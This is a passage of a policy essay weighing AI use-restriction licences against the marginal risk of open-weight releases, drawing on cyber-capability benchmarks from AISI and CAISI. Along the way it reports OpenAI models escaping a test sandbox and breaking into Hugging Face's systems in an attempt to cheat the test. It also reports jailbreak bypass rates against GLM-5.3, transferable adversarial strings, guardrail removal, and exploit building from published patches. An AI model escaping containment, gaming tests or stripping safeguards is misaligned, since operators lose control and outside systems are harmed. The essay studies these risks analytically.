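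The movement had some support. Ehmke and a colleague ran for the board of the Open Source Initiative in 2020 and lost, but she reports that their platforms won over 35% of the voting members. However, few projects adopted the licences, according to The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*. *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses* (DeVault, 2020) quotes a message in which Ehmke acknowledges that "a strong contingent" of her own working group did not think licensing was the best strategy.

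Meeker, a technology lawyer, is blunter and calls the whole approach "a publicity stunt". She argues that breaching a licence condition leads at most to an order to stop using the software, and that the terms remain after the disputes that prompted them have ended. She credits the public campaign for Chef's eventual promise not to renew its ICE contracts, since the deleted code was restored almost at once and no licence term had forbidden Chef's work for the agency.

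Some developers of JSON tools and server software wanted much the same control that RAIL's supporters want, so the desire for restrictions is weak evidence that AI is different. An idea that failed for ordinary software could still make sense for a more dangerous technology. AI licences also have a practical advantage. A project that disliked Crockford's licence could switch to another JSON library or write one, but very few people can train a substitute for a large model. This may help explain why so many people accepted the restrictions on Stable Diffusion. The advantage lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model under a permissive licence.

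### A duty not to permit grave wrongs

Ehmke's own argument is based on the developer's responsibility. She retells a parable adapted from a thought experiment by Edmund Berkeley, an early computer scientist. A rich stranger hires a locksmith to open a safe and won't say whose it is. The locksmith reasons that somebody else would take the job anyway. The safe turns out to contain plans for a superweapon, which the stranger uses to take over the world. Ehmke concludes that programmers, too, have a moral duty to prevent others from using their work to do harm.

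On this view, a developer should not knowingly give permission for grave wrongs in a model licence. A use restriction withholds that permission, much as a landlord may ban drug dealing in a lease without expecting the ban to stop every dealer. *I don't want my software to kill people* adds that authors who give their work away should have the right to limit what others do with it. This version of the argument doesn't need premise 3, because the restriction may be right even if it prevents very little.

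The parable doesn't support this conclusion well, though. Opening the safe would still have been a mistake if the stranger had promised in writing to use the contents for good. Likewise, a developer who expects people to do terrible things with a model gives them the means by publishing the weights, whatever the licence says. If the duty is as strong as Ehmke suggests, it seems to require keeping such a model private. The duty also applies to software in general, since Vargo felt complicit because of code that helped other programmers work with Chef.

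A defender can reply that the choice is rarely so stark. McDuff and colleagues observe that without use clauses, developers often must either release their work with no restrictions or not release it at all. The RAIL Initiative calls this a "moral dilemma" on its website, Responsible AI Licenses. Suppose a medical imaging model would help thousands of clinics, but a few insurers would abuse it. The developer may be right to release it and still have reason to prohibit the abuse in the license, so the clause has a modest moral purpose.

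Developers may use the clause mainly to protect themselves. In *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), an interview study of how developers document generative AI models, one developer wanted a broad MIT-style licence so that the owner would bear no responsibility for what others did. Another said his team pasted a disclaimer into every model card "just in case", so that people would know the team wasn't liable. A standard list of forbidden uses could easily become the same kind of disclaimer. How a developer responds to a report of misuse is better evidence of responsibility than the list.

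### Licences as social norms

Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who worked on the licences at the RAIL Initiative and Hugging Face, argues in *Responsible AI Licenses* that the clauses are valuable mainly for the expectations they create. Most programmers know roughly what the GPL requires of them and respect it as a custom of the community. He hopes OpenRAIL will establish a similar custom for responsible use. Through the flow-down clause, everyone down the line learns what the original developer was worried about.

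Everyone who redistributes the model also becomes a licensor and can object to misuse by the next recipient. Muñoz Ferrandis calls this decentralised control. He writes that "enforcement is not a duty" but an ability, which a permissive licence doesn't provide.

He cites *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), a study by Widder, Nafus and colleagues of how a licence affects the people who make the software. The researchers interviewed eleven members of an open-source project that builds a tool for making deepfakes. The project's leaders publicly oppose non-consensual pornography, which an earlier study had found to make up 96% of deepfakes online. Yet they had released the tool under the GPL, which allows any use.

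Several members treated freedom zero as a fact they could not change. "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that," said one leader, who had helped choose the licence. Others compared the tool to paint or Photoshop and blamed the user. Many thought deepfake technology would spread with or without them, so stopping their own work would only delay it.

The leaders did act in other ways, refusing technical help to people who wanted to make pornography and banning some of them from the project's forums. They did so partly because of outside pressure, as Google had delisted the project and GitHub had put it behind a login page. But one leader, who sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports, tried not to look because the reports helped him improve the software.

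The interviews support one of Muñoz Ferrandis's points, that a licence can shape what developers believe they are responsible for. The interviews don't show that a use restriction would have reduced abuse, because the project never had one, and Widder and colleagues did not measure how many abusive videos the forum rules prevented. They chose an extreme case and warn against generalising from it. One member thought a built-in filter would stop many people, because they want the end result and don't care how the software works. But people can ignore a licence without the skill it takes to remove a filter.

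The comparison with the GPL also leaves out the lawsuits. Fontana notes that Harald Welte, a developer of the Linux kernel's Netfilter network filter, won a series of GPL cases in Germany. In 2016 the Netfilter team called enforcement "a necessary tool" for keeping everyone to the same rules. That year it also suspended a member over allegations about how he was enforcing the GPL, and insisted that enforcers should never put money first. If every redistributor of a model can enforce its terms, some may do so for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm.

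A developer can also communicate the concerns behind a use restriction without making it binding. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source licences and, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), asks users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk applications. Users keep freedom zero, the freedom to run the software for any purpose.

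The best reply is that companies take a licence more seriously than advice. Widder argues in Stack Overflow's *can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) that the deepfake tool's anonymous users might have ignored a ban, but a clause could still prevent some harm because corporate lawyers care a great deal about licence terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) likewise expects private companies to comply because of the legal risk. If so, businesses comply as much from fear of a lawsuit as from shared norms, and that fear may fade if nobody ever sues.

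### When the conclusion is not to release the weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that developers should not openly release some future models, at least at first. They mean general-purpose models that often match or outperform people across a broad range of mental tasks. Such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They set aside licences like RAIL in a few sentences, because breaches are hard to trace once anyone can download the model, and a person planning serious harm will not worry about breaching a licence.

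Seger and colleagues therefore accept that AI creates unusual threats and that open release can make them worse, but they don't expect a licence clause to help against the most serious ones. If B stands for the benefits of open release, releasing a model with a use restriction has a net value of B − C − (1 − r)H. When r is close to zero and H is greater than B, the result is negative, and rewording the licence won't change that. Their argument doesn't support use restrictions on a model that is too dangerous to publish. A developer could still, without contradiction, withhold its most dangerous model and attach use restrictions to a weaker one.

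The word "licence" adds to the confusion because it can mean either a permit or a contract. *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, an opinion piece from February 2026, compares the strongest models to nuclear technology and calls for "licensed access" to them, which would mean controlling who may have the weights at all. Contractor and colleagues specify that by a licence they mean a contract.

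Seger and colleagues also explain why the usual security argument for open source may not apply to AI. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software tends to help defenders, since attackers could probably have found it anyway and a patch usually fixes it completely. Flaws in a model are harder to repair, and users may not want the repair. For example, someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has no reason to install an update that blocks such images. They tentatively conclude, drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, that openness favours attackers more in AI than in other software.

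Keeping weights private has serious drawbacks. Outsiders can't examine the model as freely, research slows down, and a few companies gain more control over the technology. It may also achieve little if another developer publishes a similar model the next month, as the deepfake programmers said about their own tool. Seger and colleagues answer that developers can secure some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving auditors and researchers special access. They also recognise that publication matters less if attackers could get the same capability elsewhere, so their case is strongest for a model much more capable than any that people can already download.

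In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not yet reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They cited Anthropic's warning that AI could substantially help people misuse biology within two to three years, a period that has now passed.

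## Are the threats unique to AI?

Premise 1 is that AI creates threats that ordinary software does not. Its supporters usually point to seven properties of AI models. One model can serve many harmful purposes, supply skill as well as a tool, act on its own, and have abilities that nobody knew about at release. Users can remove its safeguards, nobody can recall it or patch every copy, and it may help attackers more than defenders. Older software had most of these properties to some degree, and governments tried to restrict some of that software.

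### One model, many harmful ends

Unlike a password cracker, which does one job, a general-purpose language model can draft a scam email, write malicious code and explain a laboratory technique, so a developer who publishes one can't list every misuse in advance.

But programming languages and operating systems also serve almost any purpose, and people don't usually propose restricting them for that reason. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) notes that authorities have restricted software with narrower purposes, such as piracy programs, cryptocurrency mixers (services that hide where money came from) and hacking tools. Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, thinks powerful general-purpose models should be open by default, with restrictions only where the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures won't work.

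Generality raises both H and C in the earlier inequality, because a general model can be misused in more ways but also has more legitimate uses that a badly drafted ban would block. But a model does not have to be general to be dangerous. Seger and colleagues mention a demonstration that narrow AI tools from the drug industry could help design chemical weapons.

### Skill as well as a tool

A compiler turns code into a working program, but the user has to know how to write the code. A capable model can write it, explain why it failed and suggest a fix. The worry is that people who want to do serious harm but lack the training will no longer need it.

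Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. In an AI release, a new scientific idea is most useful to experts, code helps the less skilled, and weights help anyone who can't afford the training run. They call the extreme case the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for an unskilled hacker who runs other people's attack programs.

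As the slang suggests, software substituted for hacking skill long before language models existed. Metasploit, a penetration-testing framework (a toolkit for breaking into systems to find their weaknesses), first appeared in 2003 and is free to download. It comes with exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular flaw, and a user can pick one and aim it at a machine. Other free tools find new flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program large amounts of unexpected input until it fails.

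In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say such tools have for years been "superhuman" at finding flaws. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing and made the tools a standard part of their work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds knocked leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

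Governments have tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added intrusion software to its list. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from reporting flaws to colleagues abroad. In 2017 the member states added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the hacking tool Metasploit stayed online throughout this period.

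Written instructions are another precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

AI does go further than either precedent. A Metasploit exploit stops working once the target has the patch, whereas a model may help an attacker find another way in. A model can also answer questions, which a bomb manual can't. How much further AI goes depends on the field. In hacking, a model can both advise on an attack and carry out much of it. In biology, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skills. Guerra (2026) reports in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have used AI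 to produce novel viruses, which is alarming but is weaker evidence of what a novice could do.

### Acting on its own

An AI agent is a model connected to other software so that it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, the closed-off environment where they were being tested. In an attempt to cheat on the test, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's live systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses this break-in alongside two incidents that came to light later, one at RubyGems, a site that distributes code packages, and one at an Australian government health portal.

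The nearest precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Shevlane and Dafoe recall the Morris worm, which spread far more aggressively than expected by the graduate student who had meant it to be harmless. Nobody directed the worm after its release, but it could break into computers only by the methods its author had written into it, whereas OpenAI's models worked out their own route.

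The risk of losing control of AI is probably the largest difference between it and older software. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks societies can adapt to criminals with better tools because they have done it many times. She is much less confident about machines that are more capable than people and escape their control, since nobody has experienced that.

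This property is also the one that use restrictions handle worst. A licence binds people, but at Hugging Face the models did something that their operator, OpenAI, had not asked for. A licence for outside users would have made no difference, because OpenAI was running the models itself. A licence could at least require human supervision of agents, and OpenRAIL's ban on some fully automated decisions is a small step towards this.

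### Abilities that appear after release

Seger and colleagues note that developers have often discovered what a model can do only after deploying it. Later training can also add dangerous abilities. They think someone with the knowledge from a graduate machine learning course could do this fine-tuning, though finding suitable data may be harder. Toner adds that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. In either case, a developer's tests before release would underestimate H.

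In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) considers a stronger version, in which AI learns to build better AI. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. This contrast applies to laboratories that build one model after another, but a model file on someone's disk stays as it is until a person, or an agent with enough computing power, trains it further.

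*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that cars and social media also had effects nobody foresaw, because such effects come from how people and technology interact. That is true, but the worry about AI covers both what the model itself can do and what society does with it.

An undiscovered bug is a closer comparison. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords from web servers for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Programmers could then identify the faulty code, explain what it did and correct it. Nobody can do this reliably with a model's weights. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in its training data, though outsiders can only guess. If outsiders can't trace the source of such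 a habit, they will struggle to rule out a hidden ability.

### Removable safeguards

Safeguards in downloadable models are easy to remove. According to Seger and colleagues, a user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's guardrails at under $200. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of model versions on Hugging Face from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards.

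Users have always been able to remove safeguards from ordinary software. Anyone with a program's source code can delete its checks, and hobbyists have removed copy protection from commercial games for decades. Most open-source programs have no safeguard against misuse at all. Metasploit, a penetration-testing tool, doesn't check whether its user has permission to attack a machine. So a model without its safeguards is a greater danger than ordinary software only if its abilities are more dangerous.

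Two complications are less familiar. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital could weaken a model this way without breaking any term of its licence. The other complication affects models whose weights were never released. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. This threat, too, has a precedent in other software, since attackers can study an open-source library to find flaws in the proprietary products that contain it.

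### No recall

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the same objection to powerful open-weight models. But other published code can't be recalled either, so this alone doesn't make the threats from AI unique.

The American government feared that encryption would put criminals' messages beyond the reach of the police. In the 1990s, it restricted the export of encryption and proposed back doors that would let officials read private communications. It also opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act into Phil Zimmermann, who had released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991. Protesters printed the source code of another encryption method on T-shirts. The investigation ended without charges in 1996, and court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions.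 Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, finds that export controls on software and data have generally been far less effective than controls on physical goods. The encryption case is good evidence that digital restrictions are hard to enforce, but weaker evidence that fears about AI will also prove exaggerated. Encryption mainly protects its user, and its worst effect was to make some crimes harder to investigate. By contrast, a model that helps someone write malware or handle a pathogen contributes to the attack itself.

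Permanence therefore matters mostly in combination with the other properties. If a developer publishes a model and then discovers a dangerous ability, it can't undo the release. Keeping the weights private reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within a week.

Outsiders are also less able to fix an open-weight model than an open-source program. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code to Linux so that it runs well on their chips, and everyone benefits. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't contribute to an open-weight model in this way, because without the training data they can't predict what a proposed change would do. They can fine-tune their own copy to fix a flaw, but everyone else's copy will still have it.

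### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Seger and colleagues think openness favours attackers more in AI than in other software. They draw on Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication. Publication helps attackers if they can use the information and would not have found it anyway. It helps defenders if an effective defence exists and is easy to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several kinds of weakness.

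| Weakness | Possible defence | How easily the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
| A trick for copying a building's master key | Locks without a master key | Slowly, because someone must replace the locks in each building |
| A dangerous virus | A vaccine or treatment, though HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote | Only after development |
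| A cloned voice that impersonates a chief executive on the phone | Software that detects synthetic speech | With difficulty, because it may mean monitoring calls and flagging genuine ones |

The phone fraud really happened, and it worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. That habit is usually useful, and no software update can remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect much AI misuse to exploit social habits like this one. They also doubt that detection will solve the problem. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that when they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. From examples like these, without measuring actual attacks, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

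Even in computer security, the defenders' advantage depends on people installing the patches. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that critical infrastructure often runs for years or decades with known flaws. A power station can't always stop for an update, and the company that wrote its software may no longer exist. Defenders have to close every opening, because an attacker needs to find only one.

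Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended, but they think these places need better tools and more money. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this view some support. When the company tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it ran open models itself. Keeping capable models from attackers may therefore also keep them from people responding to an attack. But this is a single incident, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a rural hospital.

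Defenders may learn of a dangerous ability some months before attackers can use it, an interval Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". If a defence takes longer than that to reach most of the people who need it, the public is exposed for roughly the difference. Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap between the best closed models and the best models anyone can download is a few months at most. Özcan and colleagues cite an older estimate, from 2024, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

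A buffer of that length is long enough for an ordinary software patch, but replacing a power grid's control software may take longer, and developing a vaccine has usually taken years. Defenders against biological attacks have quicker options. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, monitor outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. These measures would also work against an attacker who got the recipe from a textbook.

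The case that attackers gain more than defenders is most convincing in biology, but that asymmetry comes largely from biology itself rather than from AI. A journal article that explained how to make a dangerous virus would also help an attacker sooner than it helped a vaccine maker. AI makes the problem worse if it enables more people to try. In hacking, it is harder to tell which side AI helps more. Brooks quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders "unclear".

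### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor proposed thinking of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expected it to change the economy over decades, because businesses are slow to reorganise around new tools. They also argued that people can stay in control of AI without drastic government measures, and that the best protection against catastrophe is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

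The first part of this view doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because a thief can start using a new model the same day, even if a bank needs years to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in their 2026 reply to Thompson, which bases their case on the balance between attack and defence. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have contained, at enormous cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Toner adds that the cost of reproducing any given AI ability falls quickly. If bomb-makers similarly needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

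The latest version, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), appeared in November with the announcement of a new research organisation, STABL. Kapoor and colleagues describe advanced AI as "transformative", expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a range of defences, in which resilience, currently the most neglected, "must become central".

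Resilience works against attackers who ignore licences and against models from any country, but only if somebody builds it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming. Toner, who largely shares their view, fears that if AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years and overwhelm even a serious effort.

They object to government controls on what companies may release, which can cut off honest users and grow more intrusive over time. A developer who adds a use restriction to a licence isn't exercising that kind of power, and the resilience view doesn't rule it out. But if comparable models are available under permissive licences, which Kapoor and colleagues' forecast suggests is likely, a restriction on any one model will prevent less misuse.

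### A difference in kind or in degree?

AI would differ from other software in kind if it posed a type of threat that no earlier program did, and only in degree if it made familiar threats larger, cheaper to carry out or available to more people. Agents that choose their own methods are the best candidate for a difference in kind. Most of the other properties look like differences of degree, and the inability to recall released weights is hardly a difference at all.

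The argument for use restrictions requires only that AI's threats differ in degree from earlier ones. The condition rH > C depends on the size of the harm, whether or not the harm is new. The law treats dynamite more strictly than fireworks, although both are explosives. An old threat may still have grown, so a critic cannot refute the argument just by replying that hackers already had Metasploit.

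However, advocates who argue that AI differs in degree have to show that difference, and it varies from one model to the next. A small model that sorts customer emails is less dangerous than the hacking tool Metasploit, yet an OpenRAIL licence would put thirteen restrictions on the email sorter, while Metasploit's permissive licence has none. A difference in degree could justify restricting the most capable models, and perhaps some conventional hacking tools, but not restricting every model because it is AI.

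## How much danger does releasing the weights add?

Suppose a fraudster uses an open-weight model to write a convincing email that claims to be from a company's bank. Without the model, the fraudster might have written the email by hand, bought a template or asked ChatGPT. The release added danger only if it made the fraud cheaper, more likely to succeed or more damaging than it would otherwise have been. This difference is the marginal risk, and premise 2 depends on its size. A model can be very useful for causing harm and still add almost no marginal risk if people already have something equally useful.

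### Marginal risk step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large model that people adapt to many tasks.) For the fraudulent email, the steps would look like this:

1. Describe the threat precisely. "Criminals will misuse AI" is too vague to check. "Fraudsters will use a language model to write personal emails that trick employees into revealing passwords" can be checked.
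2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters sent such emails long before language models, and closed models can write them too.
3. List the existing defences. Spam filters and two-step logins stop many of these frauds, however well the fraudster writes.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds to that existing risk, such as more employees fooled or more emails for the same money.
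5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions. For example, the whole worry may assume that writing is the hard part of the fraud, when the hard part may be moving the stolen money.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked earlier misuse studies against these steps and found many of the studies incomplete. In one from 2023, hackathon participants used a version of Llama 2 without safeguards to look for information about recreating the 1918 influenza virus. They found much of it, but nobody ran the same exercise with only a search engine, so the result can't show what the model added.

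They also assessed two threats themselves. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The judgement about images now looks more accurate than the one about software.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The 2024 paper gives no formula, but its steps fit a simple sum over kinds of user:

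M = Σ (n × Δp × h) − D

For each kind of user, n is the number of attempts per year, Δp is the change in the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attempt. D is the harm that defenders prevent because they also have the model. People who would never have tried without the model are a separate group, whose chance of success before the release was zero.

Suppose a laboratory is about to publish a model that helps people break into the computers of small businesses. The numbers in this example are invented.

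| Kind of user | Attempts a year | Chance of success, before and after | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who would not have tried | 2,000 | 0% → 1% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Working criminals | 10,000 | 5% → 6% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| State hackers | 100 | 40% → 40% | $5 million | $0 |

The added harm comes to $11 million. If defenders use the same model to prevent $4 million of losses, M is $7 million. The state hackers do the most damage per break-in but add nothing to the total, because they already had tools at least as good. Most of the added harm comes from existing criminals whom the model makes slightly more capable.

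Suppose a similar model is already online, so the new one adds only a tenth as much harm in each row and a tenth as much help to defenders. M falls to $0.7 million, although the model is as capable as before.

The sum is much less informative about rare catastrophes. If five groups a year try to cause a pandemic, the model raises each group's chance of success by one in 10,000, and a pandemic costs $1 trillion, the added expected harm is $500 million a year. If the true increase is one in 100,000, it is $50 million. No experiment could distinguish between these two increases, so any estimate of this risk relies mostly on judgement.

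The $11 million in the first example corresponds to H in the earlier inequality. Advocates of a licence clause would have to estimate how much of H the clause could prevent in each row.

### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

Hacking is the best-measured threat, and many of the measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, which range from exercises for a technically minded person with little security knowledge to problems for people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that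 was five months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break through without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

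In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same range. They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. These results come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

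| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

An attacker who can run any code on a victim's machine has effectively taken it over. Kimi K3 never achieved this on ExploitBench, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts. Small differences in the scores mean little, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives that model 21.4% on ExploitBench rather than 24%.

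By the end of the year, an open-weight model had caught up with one of the closed models that had alarmed governments in the summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, with a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on the first of three new, better-protected cyber ranges, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is effectively a tie with so few attempts. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither finished the hardest range, though two newer OpenAI models have. AISI concludes that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has broadly held at four to seven months.

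Other researchers get similar figures by different methods. The research group Epoch AI combines several security benchmarks into one index. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

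### From a lag to a marginal risk

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. But working out the marginal risk also requires knowing what an attacker could have used in the meantime.

An attacker who pays for a closed model gets a more restricted version than the one the institutes tested. To measure the American models' full ability, CAISI turned off their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers use the models with the filters on, and the provider can monitor and close their accounts. So an open model that trails by six months on a benchmark may still be the most capable hacking assistant that a criminal can use without these restrictions. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Since Mythos 5 was out of reach for a criminal outside the United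 States, the relevant comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro is whatever else was available there.

Price matters too, because cheaper attacks can mean more of them. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

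As with GLM-5.3, most people will need a hosting service or rented hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot places in the three-trillion-parameter class. This obstacle may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of the group's research, includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best AI by a year or less.

### GLM-5.3

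Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after two weeks of extra safety checks. The company reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

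The harshest assessment comes from Anthropic, which sells rival models and has an interest in showing that closed ones are safer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but that defenders can also benefit.

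Tests by organisations that don't sell a rival model also found the safeguards weak. The security company Irregular gave the official version of GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that simply asked it to build an exploit.

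The exact bypass rate matters less for marginal risk than it seems, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether by fine-tuning. The 64% to 100% range is mostly relevant to people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting service and don't know how to alter a model, though they may be a large group.

Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the benchmark scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which helps it notice what has changed. Remembering the code doesn't help it find a flaw that has been there from the start. Closed models also draw on memory in this way, so comparisons between models are less distorted than the absolute scores.

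An experiment by Epoch AI is closer to what a real attacker might do. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. Each patch revealed where the flaw was, and users were exposed until they received it, although security experts usually count on patches to favour defenders.

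Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models, so Δp is small for them. It could be much larger for a criminal who has $1,000 and doesn't know how to write a browser exploit, but neither Epoch nor AISI tested how much the model helps such a person. They measured what the model does when experts set up the test.

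### Recorded attacks

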